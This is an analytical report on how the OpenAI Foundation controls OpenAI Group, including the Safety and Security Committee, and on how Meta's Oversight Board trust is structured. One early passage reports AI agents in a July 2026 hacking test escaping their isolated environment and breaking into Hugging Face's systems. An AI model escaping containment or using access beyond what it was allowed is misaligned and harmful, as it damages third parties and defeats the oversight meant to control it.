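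The committee also had the final say over the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities critical, its highest risk level, and had paused some of its training and testing. The SSC was presumably satisfied with the precautions, though it has not explained why.

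On August 18, before that release, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model training while it adopted new safeguards, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI cited Astra's possible hacking abilities and a July incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. No public evidence shows that the SSC ordered or requested the slowdown. It appears to have been the company's own decision, so it can't be added to the two delays in Kolter's testimony.

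The power to halt a release would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious known safety failure of 2026, which involved unreleased models. In July, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later.

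The SSC's authority covers model development, so it could probably have insisted on stopping the tests if it had known about these warnings. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined.

A committee of part-time directors can't follow thousands of employees closely enough to catch this kind of problem without help. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. But as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any employee dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief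 executive. When Taylor was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

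## What it takes to change or give up the OpenAI Foundation's control

OpenAI Group's managers and investors cannot take control of the company from the OpenAI Foundation on their own. But the Foundation's board can give up control, and it nearly did under a December 2024 plan that would have made the nonprofit an ordinary minority stockholder. The directors decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a May 2025 letter.

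The conditions the two states then negotiated are the main obstacle to a second attempt. The California Attorney General and the nonprofit signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025. The next day, Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same terms. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarizes Delaware's terms.

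### One share and six approvals

Under OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, a single share of Class N stock gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). There may be only one such share. The certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, and the one share above the round number is probably the Class N share. Anthropic's Class N is an unrelated non-voting class.

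As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval before taking any of six actions.

| Action that needs approval | What the company could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Amending the Corporate Governance Guidelines | Loosen its internal rules for directors without touching the charter |
| Amending Article III of the charter, on the public benefit | Drop the mission, or the rule that only the mission counts on safety |
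| Agreeing to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and takeovers, or selling material assets | Move the business to a company the Foundation doesn't control |
| Issuing more Class N stock | Give someone else a share of the appointment right |
| Creating or issuing other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for Class B | Outvote the Foundation with new shares |
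| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Strip the Class N stock of its powers |

The last approval also applies to changes made "by way of merger", whereas Delaware's default class vote covers charter amendments but not mergers. The Foundation appoints every director, so enlarging the board does not threaten it, though that would have worked against the trust in the Lantern example.

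The approvals don't clearly cover licenses, and Fried and Reiter describe how a parent company used something close to a license to defeat its overseers. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever in 2022 gave that company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there indefinitely, and the directors lost the dispute even though they kept their seats.

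OpenAI Group could likewise license its models to a company whose directors the Foundation does not choose, as it already has with Microsoft. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032 and can sell products based on it independently, according to *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the Not For Private Gain campaign. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases by OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft.

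### How other stockholders can remove directors

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The removal power isn't exclusive because the company's certificate lets other stockholders remove directors too.

Accounts of the certificate differ on whose votes count toward removing a director. Not For Private Gain describes a two-thirds vote of the company's stockholders and predicted that the Foundation's shares would make removal harder. Fried and Reiter, citing the same article, describe two-thirds of the voting power that the Foundation does *not* hold. On their reading, the Foundation could not use its shares to protect a director, and the other stockholders would need 67% of their own votes to remove one, rather than about 90%.

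If all the stock could vote, Microsoft could have blocked a removal at the restructuring on either reading, because the other investors and employees owned only 64% of the stock outside the Foundation. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares and Microsoft bought none of them, the other investors and employees now own about 70% of the stock outside the Foundation. On Fried and Reiter's reading, they could remove directors without Microsoft's help.

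They still could not take over the board, because of the yearly limit on removals and the Foundation's right to name the replacements.

Class B stock could make such a removal easier. OpenAI Group can authorize more of it without the Foundation's approval and can issue it for an acquisition "or similar transaction". This exception would be unnecessary if Class B had no vote on directors, so Class B presumably has one. The Class N share should keep its majority in elections however much Class B the company issues. But if Class B also counts in removal votes, OpenAI Group could buy a startup with Class B stock and give the startup's owners a vote on removing directors.

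### Giving up the Class N stock

The memorandum leaves the decision whether to give up the Class N stock "in the control of" the Foundation's board. If a simple majority is enough, the directors who also serve on the company's board could decide without the other directors.

If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, it would lose its control of the company and all six approval rights, as well as its appointment right. The states might also be told about fewer changes, because the Foundation's duty to notify them applies before it consents to certain changes. If OpenAI Group no longer needed the Foundation's consent to rewrite the company's mission, the Foundation arguably wouldn't have to notify the states.

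The SSC's powers do not depend on the Class N stock, so the committee could in principle still halt the release of a model after the Foundation surrendered that stock. But investors would then choose the company's directors. If the directors ignored the committee, the Foundation could no longer replace them and would have to sue to enforce its contract.

### What a state can do in 21 days

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

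- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission in its charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares
- moving either organization's headquarters out of California

Delaware receives the same notice, except when the headquarters moves. Surrendering the Class N stock might not require a charter amendment, but it would almost certainly count as a change of control.

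Neither state has an express veto. The California memorandum requires the Foundation to pay the attorney general's reasonable costs of "making the determination", but it specifies no consequence if the determination is unfavorable. After the 21 days, the Foundation can consent unless a court stops it.

The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, including every fact the attorney general needs to evaluate the change. The state can therefore gain time by pointing to a missing document. It can also request more information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and negotiate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Whitmer agreed that the notice was meant to let the attorneys general go to court before OpenAI could escape their oversight.

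In court, California and Delaware would rely mainly on charity law. California supervises charities that operate or hold assets there, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A state could argue that the directors were giving up the Foundation's best means of pursuing its mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* made this argument in April 2025, stating that ending nonprofit control would violate the special duty owed to those beneficiaries. A state could also accuse the directors of giving away a charitable asset if the Foundation received too little in return for its control.

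The directors could answer that the memorandum leaves this decision to them, and that a large enough payment would do more good than the right to fill nine board seats. Courts often defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in the outcome. But nine of these directors also serve the company that would benefit, which would weaken their claim to deference. The memorandum preserves all of the attorney general's other rights, so California did not commit to accepting a surrender of control when it agreed to the terms.

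Three weeks is very little time to prepare such a case. Delaware's review of the restructuring lasted 384 days and involved outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. But California's attorney general can meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company executives every quarter, and a plan to give up control would be hard to hide through several of those meetings. The threat of a lawsuit may also be enough, as it seems to have been in 2025.

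### Changing the Safety and Security Committee's powers

The Foundation's board defined the SSC's authority in a September 2024 resolution, which it can presumably amend. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group makes the SSC's decisions binding on the company, and the two parties could agree to amend it. Because nine people sit on both boards, the same majority could approve the amendment for both sides.

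The Foundation promised California that the SSC would "continue to have" the authority to halt releases, so abolishing that power would break the memorandum. Lesser changes would be easier. The Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum number of days. Material amendments to the contract must reach the attorney general "promptly", which could mean after both sides have signed them. If the boards gave the SSC five days to review each model and treated silence as approval, it would keep its power to halt releases but have much less chance to use it.

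Article III of the charter says that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend that rule. But the 21-day notice applies to changes in the company's mission, not to every amendment of Article III, so an amendment that deleted the safety rule and left the mission alone might not require notice. California could still sue, because the memorandum separately provides that the charter contains the safety rule, but the attorney general might learn of the change only after the company had filed it.

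### Who can end the agreements with the states

The California memorandum has no expiry date, and ending it requires the written consent of both the attorney general and the Foundation. It has no separate procedure for amendments, which presumably also need the consent of both. Californians elect their attorney general, so a future one who thought the conditions were hurting a major employer could agree to drop them. That would not release OpenAI from its commitments to Delaware. Delaware's statement, unlike California's memorandum, is not a joint contract.

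The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum, whose only parties are the attorney general and the Foundation. If OpenAI Group broke one of the terms, the attorney general's most direct claim would be against the Foundation for allowing it. The lawyer who signed for the Foundation was a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, one of the for-profit entities, which is another reason for the Foundation to have separate lawyers.

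### An invented example: the Foundation sells its appointment right

Suppose OpenAI Group is preparing to go public in 2027, and its bankers believe investors would pay more for the stock if stockholders elected the directors. The company offers the Foundation new shares worth $20 billion to give up its right to appoint directors.

To amend the charter, OpenAI Group's board must first adopt a resolution, which takes five votes if all nine directors attend. The Foundation's board then votes on whether to approve the amendment. If Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who serve only the Foundation, voted against it and the other nine voted for it, it would pass nine to two. The memorandum does not require a separate vote of directors who have no seat on the company's board.

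The Foundation cannot give its consent yet. It notifies both states on Monday, March 1, but California's lawyers notice that the bankers' valuation of the appointment right is missing. The Foundation sends it on March 8, which makes March 29 the earliest date for consent in California.

By the middle of March, the states' experts have concluded that $20 billion is far too low, since the right gives control of a company worth more than $800 billion. The company could raise its offer, and a state that objected only to the price might then settle. If a state objected to any sale, it would have to sue before March 29 and ask the court to block the consent until trial. California could sue in San Francisco under charity law and under the memorandum, which requires the Foundation's directors to act in support of the mission. Delaware's attorney general would probably sue in the Court of Chancery.

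If no judge intervenes, the Foundation gives its written approval and votes its Class N stock for the amendment. The other stockholders have good reason to vote yes, because they gain the right to elect the board. The amendment takes effect when OpenAI Group files it with Delaware. Either state could still sue, but a judge would be reluctant to undo the sale once the public had bought stock on the new terms.

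Nobody else would be well placed to challenge the company's later choices. Stockholders above the legal threshold could sue a board that neglected the mission, but Not For Private Gain (2025) reports no case, as of May 2025, in which stockholders had enforced a Delaware public benefit corporation's purpose. Whitmer thinks such a suit against OpenAI would have a better chance than usual because its charter puts the mission first on safety. The Foundation would still own enough stock to sue, but its directors might be unwilling because most of them would have served on the company's board.

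Surrendering the Class N stock without amending the charter could be quicker. It might need only the Foundation's own decision and the notices to the states, with no company resolution or stockholder vote.

### The Foundation's stake is separate from its control

The Foundation's right to appoint the directors comes from its Class N stock, not from its 26% stake, which was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. It could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board, or give up the Class N stock and remain one of the largest owners.

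The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk as a percentage while growing in value. Not For Private Gain estimated that if the entire March 2026 investment bought new shares, the Foundation's holding fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their stock. As of September 2026, it had not said whether its own 5% would come from new stock or from existing holders, including the Foundation. If the Foundation supplied all of it, its holding would fall to about 17%.

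Dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it reduces the Foundation's voting power in ordinary stockholder votes. On Not For Private Gain's reading of the removal rule, if the Foundation held 17%, holders of about 81% of the other shares could dismiss a director. The Foundation may also sell shares to pay for its grants. The 21-day notice requirement doesn't cover sales of its ordinary stock, so the Foundation could reduce its stake gradually without having to warn the states.

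### Two opposite criticisms, and OpenAI's view

In May 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to make the nonprofit's powers durable and protect them from dilution. In November, it judged that the approval rights did this robustly. It still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but thought it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

In its September 2026 review, the campaign assessed 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant, including the Foundation's control through its Class N stock, and eight as "presumed compliant", including the six approvals and the 21-day notices. The presumption rests on the absence of any known breach, which is weak evidence because no known event had yet tested either protection. The campaign rated three commitments as potentially noncompliant, including the duty to consider only the mission on safety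 issues. It could not establish whether the SSC's contract with the company was still in place.

Fried and Reiter have nearly the opposite worry. They call the Foundation's directors "fully insulated" because investors cannot take away their power, and argue that such directors can harm investors and their own mission at once. Their main examples are the Ben & Jerry's dispute and the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Two cases are a small sample. The 2023 OpenAI board also had no director whose main job was running another OpenAI entity's safety committee, and it did not have to satisfy state-imposed conditions. But Fried and Reiter's account supports the view that investors cannot replace the Foundation's board by vote.

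OpenAI says the Foundation still controls the company. This accurately describes the Foundation's legal rights, but it does not show whether its board would keep them if investors offered a high price.

### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to list its shares but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

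If OpenAI Group wants to sell new stock that votes on directors to the public, it will need the Foundation's written approval, which gives the Foundation a strong bargaining position. In exchange, the Foundation could ask for a narrower Class B exception or an end to removals by other stockholders. New stock with no vote on directors would not need approval under the clause that requires this.

Companies often rewrite their charters before going public, as Anthropic did. Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to OpenAI Group's charter as of September 2026. It asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after going public, and asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gave.

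## Meta's Oversight Board: who appoints and removes its members and trustees

Meta put two legal entities between itself and its Oversight Board, whereas OpenAI's two boards share most of their members. Meta now has no vote on who joins the Oversight Board and cannot dismiss its members. But it chooses the trustees who approve new members, and it can replace those trustees without giving a reason.

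### The layers between Meta and the board

Meta is the settlor of the Oversight Board Trust. Under the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), last amended in December 2025, the Trust has three to six individual trustees and a corporate trustee, which is a bank or trust company that holds the money and keeps the accounts.

The Trust owns a limited liability company (LLC), which signs contracts with the board's members, pays them and employs their staff. The individual trustees and the board's three to five co-chairs automatically become managers of the LLC, but under the Oversight Board's bylaws, only the managers who are trustees decide whether to admit an ordinary board member. The trustees may not review cases or interfere with the board's judgment on content.

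| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove before the term ends |
|---|---|---|
| Board member | The board, if the trustees approve | The trustees, only for breaking the code of conduct |
| Co-chair | The co-chairs and the board, if the managers approve | The managers, without needing a reason; the person stays on the board |
| Trustee | Meta | Meta, at set times without a reason or after a formal accusation; a majority of the trustees, at any time without a reason |
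| Chair of the trustees | Meta | Meta, if a majority of the trustees agree; the person stays a trustee |

### Meta's part in choosing the first members

Meta picked the first co-chairs, who included Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, and Michael McConnell, a former US federal judge. Meta and the co-chairs then interviewed and recruited the other members together.

Meta gradually gave up its role in selecting members. By 2023, the Oversight Board was already choosing replacements for members who resigned. That year it announced that Meta would withdraw from selection entirely after helping to fill two more seats. Seventeen of the members who joined in 2020 had just begun second terms, and Meta had no part in renewing them. The board also settled on 26 members instead of the 40 it had once expected.

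Meta's influence on the membership will last for years. Members serve three-year terms and can stay for up to nine years, so those who joined in 2020 may remain until 2029, and the last members Meta helped to choose may remain until the early 2030s.

### How a new member joins

The bylaws require the Oversight Board to have members from each of seven regions. If the only member from Central and South Asia resigns, for example, the board can keep working with that one region missing, but it must fill the gap within six months. A membership committee, whose members normally rotate every year, looks for candidates, and anyone can suggest one through a public website. The committee interviews candidates and recommends a shortlist to the board.

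Members then vote on each candidate separately. On a 26-member board, 14 members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so as few as eight members can choose a candidate. The trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject the board's choice, and the bylaws do not require them to explain a rejection. If they approve, the LLC signs a contract with the new member, who does not become a Meta employee.

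The bylaws let the trustees appoint only people the board has approved. Trustees who wanted a friendlier board would have to keep rejecting candidates until the board proposed someone they liked. Meanwhile, the board would shrink as members resigned or reached the nine-year limit.

### How the trustees can remove a member

The trustees can remove a member mid-term only if they find that the member has violated the code of conduct. The board can request a removal by a two-thirds vote (17 of the other 25 members on a full board). The trustees can also act on a complaint from the executive director or the public, or on their own initiative. The bylaws expressly forbid removing members for their content decisions.

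This is much better protection than OpenAI Foundation directors seem to have, since a majority of their fellow directors can probably remove them without cause. But parts of the code are vague. It requires members to show the "highest integrity" and avoid even the appearance of impropriety, and the trustees decide whether a member has met these standards. The managers also need the trustees' consent to remove a member, but this doesn't add a second check because the same people hold both positions.

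The trustees may also be able to remove a member when a three-year term ends. Under the bylaws, members who have fulfilled their contracts automatically receive another term until they reach the term limit. However, the trust agreement, which outranks the bylaws, refers to a decision "not to retain a Board Member for an additional term". Trustees might therefore claim a right to let a member go without alleging misconduct. The rule against removing members for their content decisions would not clearly apply, because the member would have completed the term.

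Co-chairs are less secure in their leadership positions, because the managers can demote one without alleging misconduct and without a vote of the board. If each manager has one vote, the six trustees can outvote the co-chairs, who number at most five. The co-chairs often speak for the whole board. In October 2026, for example, the Oversight Board (2026) published their statement on how Meta had handled the "No Kings" Instagram account and elections in Brazil and elsewhere. A demoted co-chair could still vote on cases but would no longer issue such statements.

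### How Meta appoints the trustees

Meta can appoint anyone as a trustee except sitting board members and people with a disqualifying conflict. It has to fill a vacancy only if fewer than three trustees remain, so it can leave up to three of the six seats empty indefinitely.

Meta also appoints the chair, whose vote breaks most ties. It can remove the chair from that position only if a majority of all the trustees agree, not counting the chair's own vote. With six trustees in office, four of the other five would have to agree.

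In April 2025, the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* page listed six trustees:

- Stephen Neal, the chair, a lawyer who also sat on the board of the chipmaker Nvidia
- Kristina Arriaga, an advocate for free speech and religious freedom
- Cherine Chalaby, a former chair of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names
- Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court
- Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School
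- Marie Wieck, a former IBM executive

Trustees receive $200,000 a year and the chair $220,000, both adjusted for inflation since 2019. Given their careers, they probably do not depend on the money, but a trustee who displeases Meta can lose it. Neal also had an indirect tie to Meta, since Nvidia sells it chips for its AI work.

### When Meta can direct a trustee to resign

A trustee's first term lasts two years and each later term lasts three, with no limit on the number of terms. If Meta does nothing, a new term begins automatically. Meta can direct a trustee to resign "with or without cause" in the last six months of any term, and again during a period at the start of each later term.

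The posted agreement gives the length of that opening period as "sixtwelve (612) months", which looks like a marked change that has lost its strikethrough. Editors' markup usually puts the deleted word before its replacement, so the December 2025 amendment probably lengthened the period from six months to twelve. A clean copy of the June 2025 agreement would show whether the period was originally six months.

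If the opening period is twelve months, Meta can demand a trustee's resignation during the first twelve and last six months of a three-year term. Because the last six months of one term run into the first twelve of the next, a long-serving trustee alternates between 18 months in which Meta can demand a resignation and 18 months in which it cannot. If the opening period is six months, Meta can demand a resignation during 12 of the 36 months. The first term has no opening period, so Meta cannot demand a new trustee's resignation for the first 18 months.

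The text Meta (2020) published in October 2020 already let the company direct a trustee to resign without cause in the six months after the trustee had served two years. The Oversight Board's August 2023 version had the same rule and also allowed a directed resignation "within six (6) months of the expiration" of later terms, which could mean the six months before a term ended, the six months after, or both.

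The trustees must have agreed to the December change, because an amendment needs their approval as well as Meta's. They may have had a harmless reason, since renewal is automatic and a short period could force Meta to decide whether to keep a trustee before it had found a successor. But a trustee starting a new term must now apparently wait a year, instead of six months, before opposing Meta without risking the position.

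### Removal after an accusation, or by other trustees

At any other time, Meta can remove a trustee if anyone, in any country, has filed a complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence, willful misconduct, reckless indifference or a crime of moral turpitude (roughly, a seriously dishonest or immoral crime). The clause does not require the police to investigate or the complaint to be true. If a Facebook user filed a complaint with the local police accusing a trustee of gross negligence, Meta could apparently remove that trustee the same day. The clause does not exclude complaints that Meta itself arranged, though a Delaware court might refuse to let Meta rely on one.

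A trustee who develops a disqualifying conflict of interest normally loses the seat at once. Meta can investigate a suspected conflict, but the other trustees decide whether it exists. If it does, they can usually keep the trustee only with Meta's consent.

Trustees can also remove one another at any time, without cause. Removal requires a majority of all the trustees in office, and the trustee in question cannot vote. With six in office, this takes four votes, and the chair cannot break a tie. Four trustees could therefore remove the other two, one after the other.

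In August 2023, by contrast, removing a trustee required action by the corporate trustee as well as the other trustees' consent. The corporate trustee, a professional institution also chosen by Meta, could therefore refuse to take part. But the old agreement allowed up to eleven trustees. With six in office, Meta could have appointed five more at once, and replacing one of the original six would have given its new appointees a majority. Under the present limit of six, Meta cannot add trustees when six are already in office.

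### How quickly Meta could replace four trustees

Meta appoints every trustee, but this does not guarantee that they will all do what it wants. If Meta wanted to replace the six with people it expected to be more compliant, it would have to wait for their terms to end. How long that would take depends on how the terms overlap, and the agreement does not say when they began. All six were already trustees in August 2023, so any who remain have completed their first two years and are serving three-year terms.

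| How the six terms overlap | Longest wait to replace four, with a twelve-month opening period | Longest wait with a six-month opening period |
|---|---|---|
| All begin on the same day | 18 months | 24 months |
| One begins every six months | 6 months | 12 months |

If all six trustees' terms began on the same day, Meta would sometimes have to wait for the next resignation period, but it could then replace all six at once without needing the trustees' power to remove one another.

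That power would help more if the terms were evenly spaced. With a twelve-month opening period, Meta could then direct three of the six trustees to resign at any given time. If it replaced all three, it would have three potential allies, one short of the four needed to remove anyone. Within six months a fourth trustee would enter the last part of a term, and Meta could replace that person too. The four new trustees could then immediately remove the remaining two. One would otherwise have been safe from Meta for another six months, and the other for a year.

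With a six-month opening period, Meta could replace only two trustees at the start. It would have to wait up to six months to replace a third and up to a year to replace a fourth. The December amendment therefore probably halved the longest wait in this example.

The new trustees might still not do what Meta wants. They would have a duty to serve the Trust's purpose, which includes protecting the board's independence, and Meta could not direct them to resign during their first 18 months. Trustees who removed fellow trustees merely to please Meta could be personally liable for acting in bad faith, though an accuser would need clear and convincing evidence. Well-known judges or professors might also not want to join a trust whose previous trustees had just lost their seats.

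Even with six loyal trustees, Meta could change the board only slowly. The trustees could reject candidates and demote co-chairs. If they also have the right to refuse renewals, they could remove every current member within three years as terms expire. Meta could then remove the whole board in about four and a half years, including the longest wait to get loyal trustees, without accusing any member of misconduct. It still could not choose the replacements, because the remaining members would propose them.

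### Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's choices

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, ultimately controls the company's powers over the trustees. In 2025 he held about 61% of Meta's votes but owned about 13% of its stock, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every Meta director even if all the other stockholders vote against him.

If pension funds thought Meta was appointing weak trustees, they could complain but could not elect directors who would choose better ones. The trust agreement lets Meta as a company appoint trustees and does not reserve that power for directors who are independent of Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg can decide alone, whereas at Anthropic at least four founders have to agree before they can use their majority.

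### Whether Meta has forced anyone out

The Oversight Board's published announcements and agreements do not mention any forced departure. Maina Kiai, one of the original members, stepped down in 2023 to work on other projects. Jamal Greene, one of the first co-chairs, left in January of that year, and the board gave no reason when it mentioned his departure. In April 2026, *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, by Carozza and San Martín, reported that Evelyn Aswad, Greene's successor as co-chair, had left for personal reasons. It also announced that the members had selected Khaled Mansour as a co-chair and the trustees had appointed him.

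The six trustees named in August 2023 were all still in office in June 2025, which suggests that Meta did not replace any of them. But these documents might not reveal a forced resignation, because the trust agreement requires notice to the other trustees but not to the public. A trustee who left at Meta's direction could look like one who had chosen to leave.

### The design's defenders and critics

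Meta regards the board as a success. The company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) called it an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". The board emphasizes that Meta cannot remove its members.

Board members seem willing to disagree with Meta in public. McConnell was a co-chair in January 2025 when Fortune (2025) asked Meta to respond to points he had raised about the company. He kept the position until he reached its six-year limit in 2026, then stayed on as a member. In September 2026, the board urged Meta not to replace professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). That month, Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) drew on her experience as a board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

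This record is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the board's limited power to hurt Meta's business. The board's decisions on individual posts are binding, but its policy recommendations are not, so Meta could decline to follow the advice on fact-checking, which is much easier than removing 26 people. Meta would have a stronger reason to use its power over the trustees if the board could stop it from releasing a profitable AI model.

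Critics can point out that the trustees are supposed to protect the board from Meta but depend on Meta for their own positions. According to the trust agreement, the company has given up its authority over the Trust except for "key provisions" and in "exceptional circumstances". Meta's power to direct a trustee to resign without cause is a significant exception. Even without a threat from Meta, a trustee who wants another term has a reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

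The critics are right about the trustees, but the defenders have the better argument about individual members. A member who votes against Meta has little reason to fear losing the seat soon afterward. The risk is greater for the board as a whole over several years, particularly since Meta also pays for it. In May 2026, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that the company had secured the board's operations through 2028, but Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after that.

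## Meta's Oversight Board: who can amend its rules and withhold its money

Besides replacing trustees, Meta could weaken the Oversight Board by changing its rules or ending its funding. Meta cannot change the most important rules alone, but it can block changes to them. It can end the funding once its existing commitments run out.

### Four documents and who can amend them

The Oversight Board's bylaws rank its four governing documents in this order: the trust agreement, the LLC agreement, the Oversight Board Charter and the bylaws themselves, which include a code of conduct. If two of them conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails. The charter defines the board's authority, and the bylaws call it the "primary governing document", but it ranks third. Under the trust agreement, the trustees use the charter and the bylaws as "guidelines".

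| Document | Who can amend it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | Trustees | Meta |
| LLC agreement | Trustees | Any trustee whose role as a manager would change |
| Oversight Board Charter | A majority of the trustees | Meta and a majority of board members |
| Bylaws, Article 1: the board's membership and case reviews | Two-thirds of board members | Trustees; also Meta, for the rules on case reviews |
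| Bylaws, Article 2: Meta's duties | Meta, after consulting the board and trustees | Trustees; also two-thirds of board members, if the board would lose an authority |
| Bylaws, Article 3: users' appeals | Meta, after consulting the board and trustees | Trustees |
| Bylaws, Article 4: the Trust and the LLC | Trustees | Meta and the corporate trustee |
| Code of conduct | Trustees | Meta, for the rules on conflicts of interest, disqualification and dealings with governments |
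| Rest of the bylaws, including the amendment rules | Trustees, after consulting the board and Meta | Meta, if it would lose an authority |

"Trustees" here means the individual trustees, who exercise their powers under the bylaws as managers of the LLC. The corporate trustee has a separate say only where the table mentions it or where an amendment would add to its duties.

### What Meta cannot do alone

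Meta cannot revoke the Trust or take back what it has given. If the trustees decide that the Trust can no longer fulfill its purpose, the remaining money goes to organizations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together.

Meta has the most freedom to change the rules on appeals. Users currently have 15 days after Meta's final decision to appeal to the board. To cut this to three days, Meta would have to consult the board but would need only the trustees' consent. The trustees may not withhold consent unreasonably, so disliking the change would not be a sufficient reason. They could refuse an amendment that contradicted the Oversight Board Charter, because no bylaw may contradict it.

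The board has more protection under Article 2, where two-thirds of its members must agree before Meta can take away one of its authorities. But this protection is part of the bylaws' amendment rules, and the trustees need only consult the board before rewriting those. A majority of trustees could delete the board's veto, and Meta could then amend Article 2 with the same trustees' consent. The trustees cannot remove Meta's own veto without Meta's agreement. The board would then be protected only by the Oversight Board Charter, which nobody can amend without the agreement of a majority of the board's members.

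Another possible route is a tax clause in the trust agreement that lets Meta demand "any or all" of the Trust's assets, on 30 days' notice, in exchange for property of equal value. The clause is meant to make Meta the owner of the Trust's assets for federal income tax purposes. If Meta swapped government bonds for cash, the board would lose nothing. But the Trust's assets also include the LLC, which employs the board's staff and holds its members' contracts. Read literally, the clause would let Meta buy the LLC and, as its new owner, rewrite the LLC agreement. The trustees could decide only whether Meta was offering equal value.

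A Delaware court might well refuse to allow this, because the Trust exists to protect the board's operation. Nothing public suggests that Meta has considered it. An explicit exception for the LLC would remove the doubt, but the trustees cannot add one without Meta's consent.

### What Meta can block

The trust agreement contains a long list of actions that need Meta's consent. Without it, the trustees and the corporate trustee cannot:

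- amend the trust agreement or the Oversight Board Charter
- adopt a new investment plan or sell the Trust's property
- set up another company, or merge, reorganize or liquidate the LLC
- move the Trust's assets to another trust, or move the Trust out of Delaware
- dismiss the corporate trustee, which also takes the votes of more than 66% of the individual trustees
- agree on the corporate trustee's pay or choose an independent auditor
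- hire businesses connected with a trustee, or set aside the usual legal rules on trustees' conflicts of interest

Meta can make its consent as narrow as it likes and attach conditions. The requirement to be reasonable applies to consent under the bylaws' amendment rules, not to consent for the items on this list.

To end Meta's power to make them resign without cause, the trustees would have to amend the trust agreement, and Meta could refuse. They could instead try to create a new trust with better rules and transfer the money to it, but Meta could refuse that too.

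The LLC agreement is the only one of the four documents that the trustees can ever amend without Meta's consent. They could amend it to protect board members, for example by requiring a board vote before the LLC denies a member another term. They could also weaken existing protections. Under the version that took effect in August 2023 (Oversight Board, 2023), the managers could refuse a member another term only if they found that the member had not met the requirements of the position. This safeguard is stronger than the wording of the trust agreement, which mentions no such finding. If the June 2025 revision of the LLC agreement kept this safeguard, the trustees could still delete it without asking the board. However, any trustee could object that the deletion expanded his or her role as a manager, and such an expansion requires that trustee's consent.

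Meta could settle much of the criticism of the Trust without anyone else's approval. The trust agreement lets it give up any of its powers permanently, or delegate them to another person or organization and later take them back. For example, it could let a panel of retired judges appoint the trustees.

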